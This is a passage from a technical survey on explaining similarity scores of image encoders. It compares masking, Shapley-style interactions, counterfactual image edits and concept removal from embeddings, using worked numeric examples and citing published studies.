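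The formula also assumes that the additive model is correct, and a high correlation magnifies any departure from it. Suppose the shirt has a plain red collar that contains 10% of its red and none of its stripes, so a mask over the collar seems to isolate the red. If all the red truly contributes 0.05, masking the collar should lower the score by 0.005. But if the collar's shape contributes another 0.01, the score drops by 0.015, and scaling up to all the red gives an estimate of 0.15, three times too high. Masking the whole shirt lowers the score by 0.26 after correction for the fill, which leaves 0.11 for the stripes, just over half their true contribution of 0.20.

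The effect of a mask may also not be proportional to the amount of colour it hides. An encoder may encode a garment as red as long as some red remains visible. Hiding the collar would then remove none of the colour's contribution to the similarity, so the red would appear irrelevant even if it contributed a lot.

Even a very narrow mask cannot separate a shirt's colour from its pattern. On a shirt with red and white stripes, a mask could hide only the white ones. Filling them with grey gives red and grey stripes, so the pattern survives. Filling them with red removes the pattern and keeps the red, but only because the fill has recoloured the shirt.

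### Shapley values and interactions

Some explanation methods use a rule from game theory to divide a model's output among parts of the image. The Shapley value treats each part as a player joining a team. A player's value is the average change in the team's result when that player joins, over all possible orders of joining. The Banzhaf value averages the same change over all possible groups of other players, with equal weight for each group. The players are usually image regions, and the method masks the regions that have not joined.

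*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) treats each image segment as a player when computing Shapley values. An image can contain more than a hundred segments, and each added segment doubles the number of possible groups. The method therefore approximates a segment's Shapley value using only its neighbours, which are the segments that touch it or belong to the same concept. Kong and colleagues use few enough regions to compute the values without sampling.

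These methods handle combinations of regions more carefully than masking one region at a time does, but they use the same data. One encoder could match the shirt entirely by its stripes and another entirely by its red, yet both could lose 0.25 when the shirt is masked. If every mask hides equal shares of the two concepts, and each encoder responds in proportion, both give the same score for every masked picture. A method that uses only those scores must return the same explanation for both encoders, however it combines the scores, so it can't identify which concept produced the match.

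Treating the stripes and the red as separate players doesn't solve the problem, because we still need a rule for their shared pixels when only one player is present. If the rule is to hide the pixels when either player is absent, the value is 0.25 with both players and zero otherwise, so each player's Shapley value is 0.125. If the rule is to show the pixels when either player is present, the value is 0.25 with one player or both, and each Shapley value is again 0.125. Both results contradict the contributions of 0.20 and 0.05.

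The computed interaction between the players depends entirely on the rule. It is the value with both players, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither. The first rule gives 0.25 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.25, and the second gives 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 = −0.25, although the true interaction is zero.

Methods that estimate interactions can still separate concepts in different places. FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues for matching images with captions, treats image patches and pieces of the caption's text as players. It approximates the similarity score for any selection of visible players as

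score ≈ constant + effects of the visible players + effects of the visible pairs

It finds these effects by masking both inputs at random and minimising the squared error. One can then select a word and display only its links to the image.

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on pictures that each combined four images, with captions that named the objects. They measured what share of the total interaction had the expected sign, positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other objects. Random explanations scored 0.25. When the caption named four objects, ordinary Shapley values scored 0.37 and ordinary Banzhaf values 0.35, while FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86 depending on its settings. Ordinary values give each patch a single number that isn't tied to a particular word, so their low scores are expected. FIxLIP's high scores show that pairwise effects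 can separate a dog in one corner from a truck in another.

A caption can also help with concepts that share pixels. "Red" and "striped" are separate words, so one can hide either word and measure how strongly the shirt's patches interact with the other. But each patch is still shown or hidden with everything in it. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, for example, the strongest link in the explanation joined the text "doll" to an image patch, and one had to look at the patch to see that it contained the printed word "dollar". *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same game to a biomedical encoder, again with whole patches as the image players.

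When two photographs are compared, there are no words to separate, so the interactions are between patches of one image and patches of the other. BiLRP, the method of Eberle and colleagues, computes these interactions without masking. According to *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, BiLRP traces each entry of the two embeddings back to the pixels, multiplies the resulting maps for the two images, and adds the products over all entries. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) uses gradients instead, but also sums over the entries of the embedding to get one value for each pair of input features.

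In the two-number model, the stripes and the red each contribute 12 to the dot product of images A and B. If each image consists of one patch, the explanation adds these contributions into a single link worth 24. The limit here comes from reporting the result by location. A method that reports it by direction in the embedding could keep the two contributions separate.

### Masking with a heatmap for one concept

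A heatmap for a concept can show where to place a mask, but the mask still removes everything in the pixels it covers. Instead of covering an arbitrary rectangle, one can cover the pixels where the encoder responds most strongly to stripes, as Roberts and colleagues did for fashion photographs. This helps if the stripes are on the sleeves and the rest of the shirt is plain. But if the sleeves are also red, the mask removes their red too, and a heatmap for red would lead to much the same mask.

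Some concepts have heatmaps that cover most of an object. In Plummer and colleagues' fashion examples, the heatmap for "fashionable" on a shoe covered the high heel, the curve of the sole and the straps. Hiding those pixels removes most of what makes the object a shoe, so the drop in score is weak evidence about fashionableness.

Plummer and colleagues' own method, SANE (salient attributes for network explanation), uses heatmaps to choose a word for each image, and runs into the same ambiguity. It ranks the possible attributes by a weighted sum:

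rank score = φ₁ × confidence + φ₂ × map match + φ₃ × general importance

The confidence measures how clearly the attribute is present in the image. The map match is the cosine between the attribute's heatmap and a heatmap of the regions that affect the similarity score. General importance measures how strongly the attribute influences the similarity model as a whole, and is the same for every pair of images. The φs are fixed weights.

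The heatmaps for "golden" and "round" on a necklace may be almost identical, so the map match can't distinguish the two attributes. The choice is then based on the confidence and the general importance, neither of which depends on the partner image. "Golden" may be chosen because the necklace is obviously golden and gold is usually important to the model, even if this match depends on the round shape.

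In Plummer and colleagues' user study, accuracy on the fashion photographs fell from 66.0% without explanations to 56.7% with heatmaps. This fall may reflect the same ambiguity. Plummer and colleagues suggest that participants misunderstood why the model responded to the highlighted regions.

Some participants in the study saw random heatmaps. Their accuracy on fashion was 66.0%, the same as without any explanation, and only 20% of them called the maps helpful. So adding a heatmap did not in itself lower accuracy, but the genuine maps appeared to mislead people who trusted them. Adding SANE's attribute words to the genuine maps raised accuracy to 70.0%. On the animal photographs, though, maps and words together gave only 52.5%, less than the words alone.

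The study is too small to settle the matter. It split 59 people among seven versions, with about eight people in each. Each person answered ten questions, which gives at most 590 answers for fourteen accuracy figures, or about 42 per figure. With that many answers, the standard error of the difference between 66.0% and 56.7% is about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 9.3-point difference. Heatmaps may have misled people about fashion, but the difference could easily be chance.

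### When the heatmap marks the wrong place

A concept's heatmap may not even mark the pixels that cause the response. In a vision transformer, one can make such a heatmap by computing the concept's coefficient for each patch's token and overlaying the results on the image. But the attention layers mix information between patches, so a patch's token can contain information from pixels elsewhere. A patch can therefore have a high coefficient for a concept that appears in a different part of the image.

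Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give an example from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. A direction they named "Despair" had its highest coefficient on a patch of background floor. Using an attribution method, which assigns each input patch a share of the response, they traced the coefficient to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The direction responded only when spilled pills and a frowning face appeared together.

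Masking by the heatmap would hide the floor but leave both the pills and the face. The concept might remain almost unchanged, and one would conclude that it contributes little to the similarity score. Masking the real causes brings back the problem of interaction. The direction depends on both the pills and the face, so hiding either one removes it, and each appears to account for the whole concept.

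Han and colleagues measured how often location and cause differ by training a sparse autoencoder at every layer of the encoder and inspecting the first 100 directions in each. Before layer 9, such differences were rare and involved only directions that responded at the class token, an extra vector that summarises the image and has no location. The proportion then rose to about 14% at layer 22, where the affected directions often represented abstract or composite concepts such as "three" or "knight in armour". The researchers judged each case by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective.

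A second experiment, an insertion test, didn't depend on their judgement. They added patches in the order of either the heatmap or the traced causes, and recorded how quickly the concept's coefficient recovered. The traced order worked much better across the layers, and slightly better even for directions whose heatmaps looked correct. The test pictures were partly blank and therefore off-distribution, but this was true of both orders.

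One can run a similar check before trusting a heatmap. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) studies networks that first predict concepts and then use them to predict a label. It changes the input inside and outside the region where a concept belongs to see which changes affect the predictions. For "Despair", one would cover first the floor and then the pills. If the tracing is right, the coefficient should stay high when the floor is covered and fall when the pills are covered.

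## Changing one concept in the picture instead of masking its area

A pixel edit can also change a concept instead of hiding it. For example, turning a red striped shirt blue while keeping its stripes tests the colour separately from the stripes, even though both occupy the same pixels. Such edits range from recolouring, which takes a few minutes in an image editor, to redrawing the whole picture with a neural network. The concept's importance is again the score before the edit minus the score after it.

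### Recolouring

Plummer and colleagues used a fashion model that scores how well two garments go together. It gave a white dress and black leggings a score of 0.16. SANE, their method for choosing explanatory words, selected "white" for the dress and "black" for the leggings. When they recoloured the dress, the score dropped significantly for most colours but rose for black, the colour of the leggings.

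A dress always has some colour, so recolouring it compares two colours and can't measure what white contributes by itself. Suppose the score is 0.16 for a white dress, 0.10 for a red one and 0.20 for a black one. The importance of white is then 0.06 compared with red and −0.04 compared with black. Averaging over many colours gives a steadier figure, but it still depends on the choice of colours.

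Recolouring needs an outline of the garment and a way to change its hue without flattening the folds and shading. It keeps the shape and pattern, which a mask over the garment would remove, but it can also change how strongly the garment contrasts with the background. A white dress barely stands out on the white background of a typical product photograph, and recolouring it red gives it a sharp outline. Roberts and colleagues found that a direction for this kind of contrast affected their fashion model's scores, so part of the effect of "white" may be an effect of contrast.

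### Swapping in another photograph

Most attributes are harder to replace than colours, so Plummer and colleagues tested them with real photographs. To remove "striped" from a garment, they searched for an image without that label whose other attributes were as close as possible to the original's. They averaged three classifiers' confidence scores for each attribute, left out "striped" and compared the remaining averages by cosine similarity. In the fashion collection, only a shoe could replace a shoe. They then scored the replacement's similarity to the same partner image.

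Replacing the picture with a similar photograph that lacks the attribute needs a large labelled collection but no editing, and the result always looks natural. However, two photographs rarely differ in just one attribute. The closest unstriped shirt may also have longer sleeves, and the search can't match anything the labels leave out. Plummer and colleagues noticed that some of their replacements changed several attributes, although colours mostly stayed the same when they removed something else. They therefore averaged the change in score over the five closest photographs.

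Averaging cancels differences that vary from one replacement to the next. Suppose the stripes contribute 0.20, and the other differences in the five photographs lower the score by 0.10, 0.05, 0, −0.05 and −0.10. The average drop is then the correct 0.20. But if unstriped shirts also tend to be more formal, and formality lowers the score by another 0.05 every time, the average drop is 0.25, and adding more photographs won't correct it.

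Plummer and colleagues used these swaps to test whether SANE picks attributes that matter. The table shows the relative change in the similarity score when an attribute is inserted or removed. The middle row uses only SANE's general importance, which ignores the partner image.

| How the attribute was chosen | Fashion: inserted | Fashion: removed | Animals: inserted | Animals: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
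| At random | +25.3% | −6.3% | +2.1% | −8.5% |
| General importance alone | +28.0% | −8.5% | +3.4% | −22.0% |
| SANE | +31.5% | −11.8% | +6.2% | −24.1% |

SANE has the largest change in every column, but randomly chosen attributes also move the score. Inserting a random attribute into a fashion image raised the score by 25.3%, compared with 31.5% for SANE, so most of SANE's increase is not evidence that it chose well. Some of the change probably comes from putting a different garment in the picture. On animals, general importance alone did nearly as well at removal as the full method, so looking at the particular pair added little.

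### Erasing an object and painting in the background

If the concept is an object with its own outline, inpainting can erase it and use a network to fill the gap with what might lie behind it. A picture of a truck on a road becomes a picture of an empty road, without the black or grey patch that a plain fill would leave. Like a mask, inpainting can separate a truck from a dog elsewhere in the picture, but it can't separate the attributes of a single object.

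It can also leave traces of the object outside the outline, such as the truck's shadow or its reflection in a wet road. These traces keep part of the concept in the embedding, so its estimated importance is too low. Extending the outline to cover the shadow also removes some of the road, which can make the estimate too high. Even without a shadow, the rest of the scene may imply the missing object. In the earlier experiment, an encoder still represented the sea around a ship after the sea's pixels were removed.

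The network that paints the background introduces its own errors. In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) list visual artefacts, missing objects, inherited biases and heavy computation among the problems of generative models. A network trained mostly on pictures of busy roads may replace the truck with a car, which makes the truck seem unimportant. Inspecting the picture can reveal such a mistake, but a subtle change in texture is easy to miss.

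### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gave the generative approach its formal basis. It starts with the example of a bicycle classifier whose training pictures often also show cars. Many explanation methods would name "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle" because the two occur together. If editing out the cars doesn't change the output, the classifier doesn't use them.

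The causal concept effect is the average result of such edits:

effect of concept C = average output under do(C = 1) − average output under do(C = 0)

The expression do(C = 1) means making the concept present and leaving everything else alone. This differs from selecting pictures that already contain the concept, since those pictures would differ in other ways too. For a concept with more than two values, such as colour, Goyal and colleagues define the effect between two chosen values, which recolouring measures.

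An experiment with pictures of a single bar, which a network has to classify as horizontal or vertical, demonstrates the difference. In a biased version of the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar didn't change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that counts how often a small step along a concept activation vector raises the class score, gave colour the highest possible importance of 1.0. With balanced colours, both methods gave zero.

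Photographs are harder to edit than coloured bars. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors, one would have to replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximate this with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and redraws it from that code and a concept label. They decode the same code twice, once with the concept and once without, and compare the classifier's outputs.

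The network must have learned to separate a concept from the others for the two pictures to differ in that concept alone. Goyal and colleagues warn that it may not have, because it learns from the same pictures, in which concepts are correlated, and may draw cars when it should draw bicycles. Suppose a bicycle contributes 0.20 to a similarity score and a car 0.30. If the network also removes the car in half of the pictures when it removes the bicycle, the bicycle's average measured importance is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35.

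The definition can be used for image similarity by replacing the classifier's output with the similarity score. An average over many pairs can then hide opposite effects. In the earlier two-number example, the stripes of image A had an importance of 0.36 when A was compared with B and −0.20 when A was compared with C. The average, 0.08, describes neither pair, so the effect has to be reported for each pair separately.

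### Asking an image model to remove the concept

Goyal and colleagues had to train their own generator, but by 2026 researchers could describe the edit in words to an existing one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-Image-1, a commercial image-editing model. They used one fixed prompt to have it remove a named concept completely from each picture while "keeping it as visually similar as possible". They applied this to 2,100 ImageNet photographs and 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects. Producing these edits and a set of generated example images took about eight hours and cost about $150.

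One example removes grass, sphericity and plastic from a photograph of a golf ball. The grass has its own pixels, so removing it is much like inpainting. Sphericity and plastic share the ball's pixels, and removing sphericity also removes other properties of the ball.

To evaluate the edits, Astolfi and colleagues measured each concept's importance to a classifier's decision before and after the concept was removed. With concept vectors learned from real photographs, the importance fell by only 0.031 on average, and most changes were close to zero. A small change could mean that the edit had failed or that the concept had never mattered, so they also measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. The two drops had a rank correlation of 0.656, so edits that reduced a concept's importance more also tended to reduce the class probability more.

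This is some evidence that the edits removed the right thing, but it doesn't test whether they left everything else unchanged. An edit that removes the grass and also repaints the ball could lower both figures. The study also pairs photographs of honeycomb with four concepts, "honeycombed", "meshed", "perforated" and "crystalline", and it is hard to imagine removing one of these from a picture while keeping the other three intact.

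### Keeping the change small

Other methods generate counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered so that a classifier labels them differently. These methods are usually used to explain the classifier, so they look for a small visible change that flips the label. To explain a similarity score, one can guide the edit with a classifier for the concept, such as "smiling", and then run the similarity model on the edited picture. If the classifier relies partly on other concepts, the edit may change those too.

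A change in the classifier's label doesn't show that the concept has changed, because small, meaningless changes to pixels can also fool a network. Researchers call pictures altered this way adversarial examples. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, note that editing pixels directly therefore requires classifiers trained to resist such changes. They also found that existing methods altered the background unnecessarily.

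One remedy is to edit in the latent space of an image autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. This still counts as a pixel edit here, because the model under study receives a new picture. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* compares the two routes on 100 images, turning sorrels (reddish-brown horses) into zebras and vice versa. Some versions used a mask to limit where the picture could change. The mask came either from integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel matters, or from the gradients collected during the latent edit.

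| Edit | Mask | Distance from real images (lower is better) | Similarity to original | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 82.7 | 0.74 | 99% |
| Pixels | Integrated gradients | 26.8 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Latent | None | 70.1 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Latent | Integrated gradients | 60.2 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Latent | Collected latent gradients | 48.6 | 0.95 | 99% |

Masked pixel editing scored best on realism and similarity to the original, but its pictures had visible artefacts and many altered background pixels, while the latent edits produced more meaningful changes. The distance from real images can be low simply because most of the picture is unchanged. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same bias in evaluations of their own method.

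MaskDiME uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. It adds noise to the original photograph, then removes it while a classifier's gradients steer the picture towards the new label. At each step, the method finds the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive, 5% of all pixels for smiling and 10% for age. A mask allows only these pixels and a narrow margin around them to change, and the rest match a noisy copy of the original. A second, smaller mask limits which changes enter the estimate of the clean picture, from which the method calculates the next gradients. The method updates both masks at every step, so they can follow a mouth as it begins to smile.

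On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes, MaskDiME changed the classifier's smile prediction every time. Its edits changed an average of 2.78 attributes, compared with 5.71 without the masks. Even if the smile is counted among the 2.78, the full method still changed an average of 1.78 other attributes.

Masks help less when the concept covers a large area, as age does in a face, because more of the picture has to be free to change. The penalty on changes also affects how local the edits are. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), penalising the absolute size of the changes gave the most local edits, while penalising their squares gave broader ones. *CLEAR* (2026) also confines its edits to regions relevant to the new label. None of these restrictions can separate two concepts inside the permitted region.

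### Realistic edits and isolated edits

An edit can aim to be realistic, producing a picture that could have come from the model's usual data, or isolated, changing one concept and nothing else. These aims conflict when concepts normally occur together, as boats and water do. Replacing only the water with grass leaves the boat on a lawn. If the generator also removes the boat, the picture looks natural but has lost two concepts.

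In the face experiments, Guo and colleagues measure isolation by the average number of attributes changed, and realism by how far the changes depart from the correlations between attributes in the training data. Lower numbers suggest better results on both measures. The table compares MaskDiME on CelebA with the more local version of ACE, the method from the 2023 paper, and with RCSB, which edits inside a fixed region.

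| Method | Smile: attributes changed | Smile: departure from correlations | Age: attributes changed | Age: departure from correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 2.94 | 1.73 | 3.20 | 2.94 |
| MaskDiME | 2.78 | 2.41 | 2.22 | 3.21 |
| RCSB | 2.24 | 2.78 | 2.14 | 3.63 |

For both concepts, the fewer attributes a method changed, the further it departed from the usual correlations. Guo and colleagues suggest that MaskDiME departed further because it restricts the edit to a small area. DiME, an older method without such a restriction, is an exception to the pattern. When editing smiles, it changed more attributes than ACE and also departed further from the correlations. On higher-resolution faces, the same ordering held for smiles but not for age. Still, improving a method's score on one measure may worsen its score on the other.

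The argument for realistic edits is that an off-distribution picture can change the score just because it is unusual, as a black patch can. Realistic edits also suit some practical questions. If a shop wants to know how its recommendations would change without beach photographs, the edit should remove the sand, the sea and the bright light together.

The argument for isolating a concept is that a realistic edit can't show which of several correlated concepts produced the score. If boats always appear with water, a match between two boat pictures may depend entirely on the water, and we can only find out with an unusual picture of a boat without water, or water without a boat. Likewise, with Goyal and colleagues' bars, only a green horizontal bar or a red vertical one can show whether the network uses colour or orientation.

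Suppose water contributes 0.30 to the similarity score of two pictures, and boats contribute 0.10. A realistic edit that removes both the water and the boat from one picture lowers the score by 0.40. Replacing only the water with grass, so that the boat sits on grass, lowers it by 0.30, plus perhaps 0.05 because the picture is odd. The second edit measures the water's contribution more accurately here, but it would be less accurate if the oddness lowered the score by more than 0.10. To attribute a score to a single concept, an edit must change only that concept, and realism helps by keeping the error from oddness small.

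### Changing the embedding and drawing the result

Limiting an edit to a region can't isolate hair colour from the perceived gender of a face, because gender affects the whole picture, including the hair. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blond-hair classifier trained on data in which blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy make-up. Earlier methods that follow the classifier's direction of change can therefore alter the hair and the gender together.

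DiDAE, a method by Bender and colleagues, changes the embedding along one concept direction and then uses a diffusion model to draw a picture that fits the new embedding. It keeps the original encoder fixed. A separate code, recovered from the photograph, preserves details that the embedding doesn't determine, such as pose, layout and texture. The edit requires no gradients, which Bender and colleagues say makes it up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier method.

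Drawing the result also shows what a direction represents. In a test with railway cars, one direction had the automatic label "tracks", but the pictures showed that it represented a central view along a track running into the distance, rather than rails in general. Removing that direction would therefore also have changed the viewpoint.

The new picture can be no more precise than the edit that produced it. Bender and colleagues observe the division between the embedding and the separate code in practice, but note that it isn't guaranteed. If the code preserves some of the texture, stripes could survive even after an edit to their direction in the embedding. When ranking directions, the researchers encode the new picture and check that the intended coefficient has moved the right way. This catches edits that don't show up in the picture, but it doesn't check whether the other coefficients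 stayed the same.

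## How to remove a concept from an embedding

DiDAE edits an embedding and then generates an image to match it. Measuring a concept's importance doesn't require the image, because the similarity score depends only on the two embeddings being compared. Roberts and colleagues skip the image and edit the embedding using a learned dictionary of concept directions.

### Learning and naming the directions

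The first step is to run the encoder on a collection of images and stack the embeddings in a matrix A, with one row per image. The researchers then look for two matrices, U and V, whose product UVᵀ is as close to A as possible, measured by the sum of squared differences. Each column of V is a concept direction, and each row of U holds one image's coefficients. For an image with embedding a and a dictionary of m directions, this means

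a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

A dictionary usually has far more directions than the embedding has numbers, so many sets of coefficients could rebuild the same embedding. Requiring sparsity, meaning that most coefficients are zero, narrows the choice. Roberts and colleagues used three kinds of sparse autoencoder, which enforce sparsity in different ways. The "vanilla" kind penalises the total size of the coefficients, Top-K keeps only the K largest, and JumpReLU sets every coefficient below a learned threshold to zero.

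As with the stripe concept, people name each direction afterwards by looking at the image crops where it is strongest. The subtraction doesn't use the name, so a wrong name leaves the importance unchanged but attributes it to the wrong property. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) warn in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that labels chosen afterwards can be oversimplified or too broad.

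### Subtracting a concept from each image

To remove concept k from an embedding, one subtracts its direction, scaled by its coefficient in that image:

a without k = a − uₖvₖ

The other terms of the sum stay as they were, and so does whatever part of the embedding the dictionary failed to capture. Roberts and colleagues then add the drops from editing each image in turn. For embeddings a and b and a similarity function f,

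importance of k = [f(a, b) − f(a without k, b)] + [f(a, b) − f(a, b without k)]

Swapping the images only swaps the two brackets, which is why their order doesn't matter for any of the three scores.

The calculation takes little compute because the encoder doesn't have to process any image again. A concept with a coefficient of zero in both images has zero importance and can be skipped. If each image has 30 non-zero coefficients, there are at most 60 concepts to test, however large the dictionary is.

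The same formula extends to a group of images by averaging the importances over every pair in the group, so a group of 10 images needs 45 pairs. To explain a set of search results, one can instead average over only the pairs that include the query image. Roberts and colleagues also use a pair's list of importances to search for other pairs that match for the same reasons, ranking each candidate pair by the dot product of its list with the original pair's list.

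### Why the importances add up for a dot product

Roberts and colleagues prove a completeness theorem. If f is the dot product and the dictionary rebuilds both embeddings exactly, the importances of all the concepts sum to twice the similarity score.

The proof takes a few lines. Let a be the sum of the terms uₖvₖ and b the sum of the terms wₖvₖ. Subtracting uₖvₖ from a lowers the dot product by uₖ(vₖ·b), and subtracting wₖvₖ from b lowers it by wₖ(vₖ·a). Therefore

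importance of k = uₖ(vₖ·b) + wₖ(vₖ·a)

Adding the first terms over all concepts gives (u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ)·b, which is a·b. The second terms also add up to a·b, so the total is 2(a·b). Halving every importance gives shares that add up to the score.

Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Image 1 contains both concepts, so its embedding is A + B = (1, 1). Image 2 contains only B, so its embedding is (0, 1). Their similarity score, the dot product, is 1. Removing A from image 1 leaves (0, 1), and the score is still 1. Image 2 has no A to remove, so the importance of A is 0. Removing B from image 1 leaves (1, 0), which lowers the score by 1, and removing B from image 2 also lowers it by 1. The importance of B is the sum of these drops, 2. The total importance of A and B is then twice the original score, which matches the theorem.

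Real dictionaries rebuild embeddings only approximately. If they leave remainders e in the first image and h in the second, the total becomes 2(a·b) − e·b − h·a. Suppose the images also share a third concept that the dictionary lacks, so the embeddings are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and the score is 2. The importances of A and B are still 0 and 2, so their total is 2 instead of 4. The shortfall shows how much of the match the dictionary leaves unexplained.

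Completeness also doesn't show that the directions mean anything. In the two-concept example, one could replace A and B with two other perpendicular directions of length 1, C = (0.71, 0.71) and D = (−0.71, 0.71). Image 1 then consists only of C, and image 2 of equal parts of C and D. The importance of C is 2 and that of D is 0, so the total is still correct. But all the credit now goes to C, which is an equal mixture of A and B, even though image 2 doesn't contain A.

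### What changes with cosine and distance

The cosine similarity of the same two images is 0.71. Removing A from image 1 makes the embeddings identical and raises the cosine to 1, so the importance of A is −0.29. Removing the stripes had the same effect in the earlier example, where the other image had no stripes.

| Score | Original value | Importance of A | Importance of B | Sum | Twice the original |
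|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | −0.29 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Negative Euclidean distance | −1 | −1 | 0.83 | −0.17 | −2 |

The sum rule holds only for the dot product, because the proof splits a·b into separate terms and the cosine's division by length prevents this. In the cosine row, removing B from image 2 leaves (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine is undefined and the table counts it as zero. Giving both images a third concept, this time with its own direction in the dictionary, avoids the zero vector, but the rule still fails. The importances then sum to 0.93, while twice the score is 1.63.

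Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 before storing it, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. Subtracting a concept changes the length, so the two differ after an edit. A gets an importance of 0 if the edited vector is left as it is, and −0.29 if it is scaled back to length 1. To explain a system that always rescales its embeddings before comparing them, one should rescale the edited ones too.

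### Projecting a direction out

A concept activation vector, learned from labelled examples, can replace a dictionary as the source of a direction for one chosen concept, but it doesn't come with a coefficient.

To remove the concept, one can use the dot product between the embedding and the direction as the coefficient. For a direction v of length 1, the edit is

a′ = a − (a·v)v

and the result is perpendicular to v. This is called projecting the direction out. It matches the dictionary's subtraction if the directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and rebuild the embedding exactly. Otherwise the two edits can remove different amounts. Projection also changes most images that lack the concept, since a·v is rarely exactly zero. A sparse coefficient often is, and the subtraction then leaves the image alone.

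*Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) uses projection on a model that matches images with captions. It averages the embeddings of two candidate captions, projects this average out of the image's embedding, rescales the result to length 1 and recomputes the scores. This never changes which caption scores higher for a given image, because the shared part added the same amount to both scores, but it can change how the image compares with other images. Removing a concept can therefore change a score substantially without changing a particular ranking.

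To remove a concept while protecting a list of others, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* introduces a method called Ortho. It finds the smallest change that makes the embedding perpendicular to the unwanted direction and keeps its dot product with every other listed direction the same:

a′ = a − CG⁺(Cᵀa − t)

The columns of C are the concept directions, G is CᵀC, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when G is not invertible. The list t contains the target dot products, which are zero for the removed concept and the original values for the rest.

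The paper defines ideal erasure slightly differently, as making the removed concept's cosine with the embedding zero while keeping all the other concepts' cosines the same. This is impossible in the two-number example. Image 1 has a cosine of 0.71 with B, but any vector perpendicular to A points either along B or directly away from it, so its cosine with B is 1 or −1. Ortho gives (0, 1), which preserves the amount of B but not its cosine. So whether an edit preserves the other concepts can depend on whether one measures their amounts or their cosines.

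### Taking directions from words

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training brings the embedding of a picture close to that of its caption. One can therefore get a direction for "striped" without labelled images by embedding several sentences about striped things, averaging the embeddings and scaling the average to length 1. For image encoders without a matching text encoder, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* learns a linear map from their embeddings to CLIP's and another back.

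CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of its space, a separation known as the modality gap. The usual correction is to subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding. This may not be enough, because *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) allows for a concept having different directions in image and text embeddings.

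Suppose that stripes have the direction (1, 0) in image embeddings, but the word "stripes" gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). An image with the embedding (3, 0) contains only stripes. Projecting out the word's direction leaves (1.08, −1.44). This edit keeps 36% of the stripe component and changes the second component, which represents something other than stripes, from 0 to −1.44.

SpLiCE (sparse linear concept embeddings) builds a whole dictionary from words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of a large image collection, after removing near-duplicates. For each image, with its centred embedding z, they find the coefficients w that minimise

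‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

where the columns of C are the centred word embeddings and no coefficient may be negative. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the embedding. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, and the researchers set λ so that between 5 and 20 of them are non-zero. They rule out negative coefficients because most concepts have no opposite, and it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean.

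Each direction already has a name, so nobody has to interpret image crops. To remove a concept, one sets its coefficient to zero and rebuilds the embedding from the remaining words. Bhalla and colleagues did this with "glasses" and "eyewear" on photographs of celebrities. Without further training, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for glasses, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for gender. With classifiers trained on the coefficients, it fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender. They call the edit surgical, but gender is the only other attribute in this test, and glasses overlap little with most of the features that distinguish men's faces from women's.

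SpLiCE assumes that CLIP represents an image roughly as a sum of its concepts. It tests this by placing one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right, then approximating the combined image's embedding as a mixture of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The best mixture weighted the two nearly equally, with weights between 0.42 and 0.48, but its cosine with the actual embedding was only about 0.76, an angle of about 40 degrees. The two pictures also occupied separate areas, so the test doesn't show that stripes and red add up in the same way when they are on the same shirt.

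Rebuilding the embedding is a weakness for explaining similarity because it discards everything the words don't capture, even when no concept is removed. Bhalla and colleagues found that their rebuilt embeddings often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from a dictionary of random directions, though theirs worked much better for classification. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* dropped SpLiCE for one type of network because rebuilding alone often changed the predicted class.

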